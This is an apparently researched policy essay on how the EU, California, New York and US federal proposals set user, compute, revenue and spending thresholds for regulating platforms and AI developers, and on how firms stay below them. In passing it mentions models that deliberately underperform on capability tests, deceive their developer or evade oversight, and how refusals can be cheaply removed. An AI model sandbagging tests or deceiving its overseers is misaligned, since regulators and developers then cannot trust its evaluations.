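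Hacker and colleagues discuss this kind of risk under the heading of AI inside institutions. Their example is predictive policing, where a system trained on past arrests sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, which entrenches biased decisions. The severity of the harm depends on the decision, so the system's purpose is a better proxy. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are based on purpose and apply regardless of a system's reach or compute.

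A regulator that looks at one model at a time will miss another kind of harm. Hacker and colleagues warn that many models could fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. Suppose five lenders each use their own small model, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. If the errors are independent, an applicant has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all five. If the models all make the same mistakes, 10% of applicants are wrongly refused a loan by every lender, even though each model is as accurate as in the first case.

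No threshold for a single service or model would detect this, however low legislators set it. A regulator would have to compare different lenders' decisions on the same applicants.

### Harms that need both

Persuasion is the clearest example of a harm that depends on both ability and audience. The slightly biased chatbot in the earlier invented example would change 50,000 minds among its 50 million users. A much more persuasive model that changes one mind in 20 would change only 1,000 if it had 20,000 users, but 2.5 million if a company put it into the popular chatbot. Neither trigger alone would measure how much the danger had grown, because the user count stays at 50 million when the company switches models, and the model's test scores don't change when it gains a mass audience.

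Scam advertising is a real example, though the AI capability involved is modest. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. AI makes such fakes convincing and cheap to produce, while Facebook and Instagram supply the audience.

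Here too, the user threshold had already covered the platforms for years. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta identified the problem in its first four annual risk reports, but the problem remained largely unchanged. A compute trigger would have added little, because the scammers could use ordinary image and video tools. It might add much more when a frontier model is used to persuade people, because the model's developer is better placed than the platform to find out how persuasive the model is.

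The law covers models inside designated platforms, but in a way that could miss such risks. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if the DSA's risk rules already apply, regulators should presume that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform's assessment examines the model and the platform together. X's reports didn't mention Grok, so if regulators had applied the presumption there, they would have had no assessment of the model to rely on.

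## How firms stay below each kind of threshold

Companies have already argued with regulators about how large their services are, and AI developers have several ways to keep a model's compute figure low. These practices take four forms that deserve different responses, though critics often call them all gaming. A company may honestly choose the reading of an unclear rule that gives it the lowest number. It may know the correct number and report a lower one. It may rearrange its business on paper, for example by describing one app as two, without users noticing any difference. Or it may change the business itself, by closing a feature or training a smaller model.

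A firm that falls below a threshold by actually changing its product may do what legislators wanted, but it can also leave the danger unchanged. If a pornography site starts checking ages, loses a third of its visitors and drops below 45 million users, fewer children see its videos. But a developer that uses less compute and better data can stay below the EU's compute threshold with a model that is just as good at hacking.

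### Zalando and the users it could not separate

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods through a "Partner Programme". The Commission counted all of the shop's more than 83 million monthly users when it designated Zalando in April 2023. Zalando put the number at about 30 million, well below the threshold. It argued that only the Partner Programme was an online platform, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*, a record of the dispute.

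The General Court agreed with Zalando that selling its own goods doesn't make a shop a platform, because the shop isn't storing information for anyone else (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). The remaining question was how many of the 83 million users had come across the partners' goods.

Zalando based its 30 million on the value of the partners' sales, in effect counting about 36% of its visitors. But the DSA also counts people who only look, and a visitor who buys Zalando's own shoes may have looked at several partners' shoes first. If 36% of the products on the site came from partners and each visitor looked at ten products at random, only about 1% of visitors would see no partner's product, and the count would be about 82 million. Even if each visitor looked at two products, the count would be 49 million,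 still above the threshold.

Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen partners' goods. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, they shared a product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. On 3 September 2025, the court held that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the partners' information, and dismissed the case.

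Zalando's estimate of its users looks more like the result of an honest dispute over an unclear rule than an attempt to deceive. Courthouse News reported that Zalando had complained that the definition of an active recipient was vague. After the judgment, Zalando told heise online, in *Classification as VLOP*, that the lack of a common counting method led to inconsistent application of the law, and that it would appeal. The complaint is fair, since the Commission has the power to set a binding method. But sales were a poor basis for the estimate under any reading of the rule that counts people who browse without buying.

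Under the ruling, it counts against a company if it doesn't know how many users see outside sellers' goods. Mixed services therefore have a reason to keep better records, and perhaps to redesign their sites. If Zalando moved outside sellers' goods to a separate section and only 38 million people a month opened it, the shop would have a good case for leaving the top tier. Fewer people would then see those goods, which would also reduce the risk that the duties address.

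WhatsApp shows how the count works when a company can separate its users. It combines private messaging with Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience. The European Commission designated it in January 2026 because Channels alone had reached 45 million users in the EU, according to *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). People who only sent private messages didn't count towards the threshold.

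### Telegram's 41 million

Telegram also combines private messages with public channels. It reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was below the threshold, according to Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold*. The Commission began to examine how Telegram had calculated this figure. Officials suspected that Telegram had understated it, according to Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to calculate the number itself.

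The Commission also used estimates from companies that measure internet traffic. One of them, Similarweb, estimated that Telegram had 50.7 million monthly Android users in just seven of the EU's 27 countries, according to *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Users with iPhones and those in the other 20 countries would have added to that total.

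These estimates don't prove that 41 million was false, because people who used Telegram only for private messages wouldn't count. With 70 million EU users in all, the app would reach the threshold only if at least 64% of them used its public parts. A traffic company can estimate how many people open an app but can't easily tell what they read there, so the Commission would need Telegram's own records to settle the question.

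The Commission later told the European Parliament that it hadn't designated Telegram, and that Belgium's regulator supervised the company because its EU legal representative is there. The suspected misreporting therefore remained unconfirmed. The episode shows that a regulator can challenge a reported number with outside data, though such data may be too crude to replace it.

Some companies give outsiders even less to check. Discord (2026), a chat service with public communities, states only that its number of EU users for the second half of 2025 was "well below 45 million". Outsiders can't tell from this whether Discord has 10 million EU users or 35 million, or how fast it is growing.

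Other companies have published numbers that brought them extra duties. The Brussels Times reports in *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) that all three services were declared to be above the threshold. Rijo (2026) gives Reddit's figure as 57.2 million in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Roblox is more telling, because a slightly larger allowance for duplicate accounts would have brought it below the threshold. The company may have judged that the risk of a dispute outweighed the benefit, or it may have counted honestly.

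### Apple's three browsers

In 2023 Apple argued that its web browser, Safari, was three separate browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Mac computers. The dispute arose under the Digital Markets Act, which also uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Apple accepted that the iPhone version met the Act's thresholds, but if its argument had succeeded, the iPad and Mac versions would have stayed outside the designation.

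The European Commission's designation decision, *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), counts Safari on iPhone, iPad and Mac as a single browser. Apple had pointed out that people browse differently on each device, and that the iPad and Mac versions had a sidebar which the iPhone version lacked. The Commission replied that people use all three versions to view and interact with websites, and that Safari synchronises bookmarks and passwords between devices. It also noted that Apple's own website advertised the browser with the words "Same Safari. Different device".

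Under the anti-circumvention clause in Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can still designate a company that splits up a service, by contract, technical means or otherwise, to avoid the user thresholds. Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, which sets the threshold for very large platforms, has no such clause.

Apple didn't challenge the Safari decision in court, but it challenged a similar one about its five App Stores, for iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and televisions, and lost. The General Court (2026) held on 8 July that customers and developers use all five for the same purpose, to buy and sell apps. The court added that the Commission may consider every relevant fact showing that several services are one, partly to stop companies from circumventing the law.

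In the same judgment, the court explained why a split sometimes succeeds. The Commission had accepted that Apple's operating systems for phones and tablets were separate services. The court found this consistent, because the law defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls, whereas an app store does the same job on any device. A company that wants to count its products separately therefore has to show that they differ in purpose, not just in screen size.

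### Splitting an AI service

An AI company could make Apple's argument with a better chance of success. Searching the web and talking to a model are arguably different purposes, even when one app offers both. ChatGPT's figure of 159.1 million users already covers only people who use its search function. If a company moved search into a separate app with its own records, the Commission would find it harder to count users of the rest of the chatbot. The Commission similarly leaves WhatsApp's private messaging out of the user count for Channels.

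The company could also change how search works. For example, a chatbot with 100 million EU users might search the web without being asked, so that 60 million people see search results each month. If the company makes users press a button to search, and only 40 million do, the chatbot drops below the threshold even though just as many people use it. The risk from misleading search results may fall because fewer people see them. The risk to a lonely teenager who never searches stays the same, and other users may get worse answers because the model now relies on what it learned in training.

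A company can also lower its user count by leaving out visitors without an account. India counts only registered users, which excludes these visitors. The DSA includes them, but a company may not know how many of its logged-out visitors it has already counted as account holders. If it has 38 million account holders and 30 million logged-out devices, the number of people could be anywhere from about 38 million to 68 million. A company that published 38 million would be assuming that every logged-out visitor also had an account.

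The Commission might answer, as it did to Zalando, that a company that can't separate two groups must accept the higher number. A court might not agree, because the Zalando judgment was about what people had seen, not about counting them twice, and the DSA doesn't require companies to track visitors. A company could narrow the range by surveying a sample of users, without tracking everyone.

These moves by AI companies are only predicted. OpenAI published a number three and a half times the threshold, so small adjustments would gain it little.

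### Compute that does not count

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training compute. Developers routinely use distillation to make models cheaper to run, so it is no sign of bad faith. But it makes a model's own training compute a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

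The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, but include the compute used to generate training data, even data the developer later discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the following invented example, a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by a teacher with 400 billion active parameters.

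| Activity | Compute in FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens with the teacher | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training the student | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |

If the developer keeps the generated data private, the student's total is 1.06 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. If the data is public, the same model's total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission makes this exception for public data because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

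The Commission treats merging differently. If a developer combines the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, both training runs count, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the threshold. A developer that distilled the same two models into a third wouldn't have to count their training. One justification is that a merged model contains the original models' parameters, while a distilled model has to learn from examples and usually loses some capability. Another is that the model being distilled may belong to a different company, which may never have disclosed its compute.

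Letting a finished model reason for longer has a similar effect, because that compute doesn't count toward the threshold either. In both cases the Commission can still designate the model for its capabilities, but someone has to test it first.

### Modifying another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

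If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a top-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that passes the relevant threshold when modifying a top-tier model becomes a top-tier provider and has to notify the Commission. The table applies the rule to four invented cases.

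| Original model | Compute for the modification | A third of the relevant figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier, 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 10^25 | The modifier isn't a provider |
| Top tier, 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | The modifier becomes a top-tier provider |
| Top tier, compute unknown | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | The modifier becomes a top-tier provider |
| Below the top tier, 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | The modifier isn't a provider |

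The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on an extra trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and ten times as much for one with 100 billion. Under a fixed threshold, a company could exceed the limit by making this change to the larger model, while a company that made it to the smaller one stayed below.

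The model in the last row has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than the EU's threshold. But based on compute alone, neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the original developer used less than 10^25 FLOP and the second company used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still find that the modification was significant, or designate the model by decision, but only if it learned of the model.

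Several companies modifying a model in turn could add more compute than a single company could without reaching the one-third mark. If three companies each added 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the first row, one after another, the total would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25, and each would have used less than a third of the compute behind the version it started from. The one-third rule compares one modification with one original and doesn't add up successive modifications. The Commission expects few companies to reach the one-third mark for now, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

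The rule is also a poor measure of danger. A company can often remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and the result may be much riskier than a version trained with a third more compute to improve its French.

### Testing whether the behaviour changed

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct test in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, one of the six studies for the Commission's research service. They would measure the original and modified models in four broad areas, such as comprehension and reasoning, and add up the differences to determine how much the modification changed the model's behaviour.

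If the original scored 4, 4, 3 and 3 and the modified version scored 4, 4, 4 and 5, the total difference would be 3. A regulator that set the limit at 2 would treat the modified version as a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a limit, because they regard choosing one as a policy decision that needs data on how many models each possible limit would affect.

They prefer adding up the differences in scores to taking only the largest one, because the total also captures a series of small improvements. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each raising a different score by one point. A regulator that compared each version only with the previous one would find a difference of 1 every time, but one that compared the last version with the original would find a difference of 3. The one-third rule does not protect against small steps in this way.

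A second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions. Two models can both score 80% on a test but get different questions wrong, and comparing only their scores would miss this. The method suits narrow fields. For example, a regulator worried about biological weapons could use questions about biology. But the result depends heavily on which questions the regulator chooses, and covering everything a general model can do would take too many questions to be practical. The study therefore favours the four broad scores.

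Because of that choice, all four scores may stay the same when a company trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and they might barely change when a model improves greatly at hacking alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest measuring tendencies as well but leave the method to later work.

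They also consider proxies for a change in behaviour that are easier to measure, including the cost of the modification, the compute it took, and the amount and variety of the data. Compute doesn't work as a proxy for every kind of change. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, takes hardly any compute but can make the model worse. Removing an ability is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. They recommend experiments that apply common modifications at varying strengths and measure the effects. The one-third rule is a proxy that hasn't been tested this way, though a company can apply it without running any benchmarks.

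### Unreported training and weak tests

A developer could also leave a training run out of its total or fail to report a model. Small errors are hard to distinguish from deliberate ones because the guidelines accept an estimate that the provider honestly believes is accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Any report above about 7.7 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true figure above the 10^25 threshold, so a regulator has reason to ask how the provider reached its estimate.

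If a provider fails to report a model it should have reported, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The top-tier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the day the Commission found out, so a provider can't lawfully delay them by keeping quiet. To find an unreported model, the Commission would need records of chips and electricity, a tip from an employee, or test results that look too good for the reported compute.

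Developers can also keep a model out of the EU market. If the original developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company still builds the model into a product there, the second company becomes the provider. Withholding a model is lawful and changes where it is offered, but it does not address harms that cross borders. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't always work, because the guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company relies on it to provide a service to others. A model used only for research can still count as off the market.

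A model may test below a capability threshold because its developer tested it half-heartedly or because the model deliberately underperformed. The main remedy is testing by outsiders.

### What employers and banks do

Other fields offer better evidence that firms stay small to avoid regulation. In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, including one that requires them to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees. More than twice as many manufacturers had 49 employees as had 50. From this distortion in firm sizes, they estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

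Some of the firms that reported 49 employees were larger than that. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared the headcounts in firms' tax returns with payroll records. The cluster of firms at 49 employees was much smaller in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms had misreported their size rather than limited their hiring. A regulator with only the tax returns would have mistaken this misreporting for limited hiring.

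US banks face heavier rules at certain asset sizes. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion, banks just below them grew more slowly, according to *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018). *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used the pile-up of banks below the thresholds to estimate what the rules cost, and found the cost substantial but well below what the banks had claimed. Estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules may be overstated too, since they often come from the companies that would pay it.

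The comparison with AI fits training compute better than user numbers, which a company can't set in advance. Even for compute, the incentive to stay below the threshold matters mainly to companies that would otherwise have ended up near it. A French firm that needs 200 workers doesn't stop at 49, and a developer that wants to compete at the frontier won't stop at 10^25 FLOP when its rivals use many times as much.

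Such behaviour would also be hard to detect among AI companies. The French researchers had records of many thousands of firms, whereas the DSA's top tier has 28 services. Outside estimates of training compute are often too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25, so public data probably wouldn't show whether a few developers were deliberately stopping just short of the EU's threshold.

### Matching the remedy to the practice

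The table gives the most suitable remedy for each practice and the evidence that companies have used it.

| Practice | Most suitable remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a favourable way to count users | A binding method, and the higher figure if the company can't separate its users | Seen at Zalando |
| Understating the number of users | An estimate by the regulator, followed by an audit of the company's records | Suspected at Telegram |
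| Presenting one service as several | An anti-circumvention clause and a test of common purpose | Seen at Apple |
| Moving search out of a chatbot | A definition that covers the whole chatbot | Predicted |
| Distilling a large model into one below the threshold | Designation based on capability | Distillation is common, but its use to avoid the law is only predicted |
| Modifying a model in small steps | Comparison with the first version | Predicted |
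| Hiding a training run | Audits of chip and electricity records, with fines | Predicted |
| Stopping just short of a size threshold | Averages over time, or duties that increase gradually | Seen among French employers and US banks, predicted for AI |

Anti-circumvention clauses work best against changes made only on paper, because the regulator can show that nothing has changed for users. They work poorly against real changes to a product. If OpenAI made search optional because many users disliked waiting for it, the Commission would struggle to prove that OpenAI did so to avoid the DSA, and it isn't clear that the Commission should try.

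Look-back periods need similar care. US banks lose an exemption from a cap on debit-card fees if their assets reach $10 billion on the last day of the year, so a bank just above that level has a reason to shrink for that one day. The DSA's six-month average is harder to manipulate. Since 2020, France has applied many duties only once a firm has stayed above the headcount threshold for five years in a row, so that hiring one more worker is less of a risk. A five-year delay might suit a duty to set up a works council, but most AI models would be obsolete before the duties began.

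A regulator could count part of the compute used to train a teacher model towards the student's total, so that a developer would gain less by distilling its own large models. But a tiny model for translating menus on a phone could then inherit enough compute to enter the top tier. To avoid this, the regulator could use inherited compute only to decide which small models to test, and base designation on the results.

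## Designating the firm by revenue or research spending

Entity-based regulation designates a company by facts about it, such as its revenue or how much it spends on AI research, and applies the extra duties to everything the company develops. A developer can keep a model under a compute threshold by distilling it from a larger one or by having several companies modify it in turn, but neither method helps much under this approach.

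### The case for regulating the company

The best-known argument for this approach is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. It starts with SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, from the same year, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill because it was small, yet it beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will become a worse guide to danger however often regulators update the threshold.

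A capability trigger probably wouldn't work much better for now. Experts disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. A developer that gets extra duties when it discovers a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look for one.

A deeper objection to regulating models individually is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded new training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other is a weak model trained on secret data about them. A regulator that examined each model separately might see little wrong with either.

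Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its procedures, so much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve each drug separately because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They favour spending as the test because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can keep track of those companies. A high threshold also exempts start-ups. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they suggest that a law could count spending on compute alone.

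They leave the duties mostly open, partly because they may disagree about the details, but they think some transparency is warranted. A company could be required to disclose regularly any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, and to report especially risky decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one, a question the EU tries to settle with its one-third rule. Stricter options include a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors, and licences with constant inspections, as in nuclear power.

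The examples of theft and sabotage are good reasons for duties that cover the whole company, but they don't show that research spending is the right trigger. A law could designate a developer because of one large model and then regulate everything the developer does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step, and California adopted a version of it less than three months later.

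### The laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers of developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

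The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

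New York will apply the same two tests from 1 January 2027, under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The original version covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

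| Duty | Which developers | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Alert an authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
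| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Yes | Not in the Act |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large only | Yes | Yes |
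| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large only | Yes | Not in the Act |
| File a statement of ownership and help pay for the regulator | Large only | No | Yes |

The most important of these duties is to publish a safety framework. It must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own risk thresholds, but it can be fined for not following its published framework.

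The framework also has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. That addresses a weakness of rules that apply only once a model has customers. But SB 53 regulates less of the company than Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. The framework applies only to frontier models, so it doesn't have to cover a weak model with dangerous biological knowledge. The security provision mentions model weights but not secret training methods.

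The duty to report incidents is narrow too. In both states, stolen weights or loss of control must be reported only if someone is killed or injured. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably have to be reported only if it caused over $1 billion in damage or if the models had deceived their developer. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

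### Federal proposals

By early December 2026, no reported federal law or court ruling had displaced either Act, but both face federal opposition. In late 2025, a White House order called on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the White House's policy of light regulation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An executive order can lead to lawsuits but can't repeal a state law. Congress could override both Acts, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

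Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first drafted a federal law that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

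The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute test and combines revenue with research spending. Both amounts are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

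The revenue threshold for the lower tier works out at about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's. Large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit, and very large ones would also have to let a licensed organisation assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough. California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 in response to objections to the bill, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

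According to the same analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. California's Department of Technology must now recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if a company with a small budget built something dangerous.

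The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries that the definitions in different laws will diverge. It wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a single definition based on capabilities. That would make the rules more consistent across the country, but it would again give firms an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, unless the government did the testing itself.

### Three invented firms

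Suppose a retailer has trained a fairly small general-purpose model for its shopping assistant, a laboratory has trained a very large model but sells almost nothing, and an AI company has a very large model and many paying customers. None has affiliates.

| | Retailer | Laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue last year | $40 billion | $20 million | $12 billion |
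| Revenue over three years | $115 billion | $30 million | $20 billion |
| General-purpose AI spending last year | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $8 billion |
| General-purpose AI spending over three years | $3 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion |
| **SB 53** | No duties | Basic duties | Basic and large-developer duties |
| **RAISE Act, from 2027** | No duties | Basic duties | Basic and large-developer duties |
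| **FRONTIER Act, if passed** | Not a frontier developer | Below both upper tiers | Very large |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger** | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The retailer has no duties under either state's law, even if 80 million people use its assistant. The EU would presume that the same model belongs in its top tier, because training it took five times the threshold amount of compute.

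When the laboratory releases its model, it must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. The laboratory doesn't have to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or reveal the result if it does. It may not make a materially false statement about that risk, and it must report serious incidents. But both Acts reserve their civil penalties for large developers, so the state would need another law to punish the laboratory for breaking these rules. In California, its safety staff could still sue over retaliation.

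The AI company has all the duties in both states. It must publish its framework and risk assessments and report on internal use. In New York, it must also file its ownership statement before it can develop or offer a frontier model there. If it ignores its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.008% of its annual revenue. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, which is still small for a company of this size, and the company may worry more about bad publicity than the fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $360 million.

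### Ability to pay and danger

Revenue measures what a company can afford, but the laboratory's model would be as dangerous as the AI company's if both had the same abilities. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and accepted that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

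The compute test already spares a start-up with 30 employees and a modest model, as it should. The Commission's cost estimate for the EU's threshold implies that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost hundreds of millions of euros. A laboratory that can raise that much can pay a few people to write a safety framework. The revenue test will make more sense as computation gets cheaper and smaller firms begin to pass 10^26 FLOP.

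A revenue trigger also takes effect late. Suppose the laboratory starts selling its most powerful model in January 2027 and earns $3 billion that year. California would not treat it as a large developer until January 2028. A spending trigger could have covered it while it was still training the model, especially one that counts planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's does. New York's original $100 million test would also have covered the laboratory.

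Revenue is easier to use because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes. Research spending is harder to define. If a developer buys $2 billion worth of chips and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show $400 million a year, well below a $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting money when a company pays or owes it, whatever the accounting treatment. But if the chips also run the finished model for customers, someone still has to decide how much of the $2 billion counts as research.

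Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for raising this kind of question, but their own trigger raises it too. Their sample definition covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which lawyers could argue about for years. These disputes would matter less than those over compute, though, because a company that spends $8 billion a year is covered on any reasonable reading. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation. Unless those costs are excluded, a developer just below the $1 billion threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers.

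### Affiliates

Without a rule on affiliates, a rich parent company could put its frontier model into a subsidiary with no sales. Both states therefore add the revenue of any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. The laboratory would become a large developer at once if the retailer bought a controlling stake in it, but not if the retailer bought 30% of the shares without gaining control. A 30% stake with a veto over the budget is harder to classify, because neither Act defines control.

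If an investment fund controls both the laboratory and a supermarket chain, the rule counts the supermarkets' sales towards the laboratory's total, although a regulator can learn nothing about AI from them. Counting these sales is easier to defend if the purpose is to identify who can afford the duties, since the fund could pay for meeting those duties.

California adds up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. If one subsidiary trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another continued with 2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary would have exceeded the 10^26 threshold. California could argue that the parent trained the model. New York's law is clearer, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

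Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such manoeuvres, for example through common-control tests in banking. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. Their reply seems right for deliberate evasion, but less so for a start-up with several large investors and no clear owner.

They have a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. They concede that a rule for the biggest spenders might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good solution for the other companies. They still think the leading developers would need their own rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

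### Revenue as a measure of reach

More customers usually mean more revenue, so a revenue test might also identify developers whose models reach many people. The test works best for models that other companies pay to use. If 1,000 companies run apps on one model and each pays the developer $600,000 a year, the developer earns $600 million and meets California's revenue test, even if each app has too few users for the DSA's top tier. The state can learn this from the developer's accounts, without collecting user numbers for all 1,000 apps.

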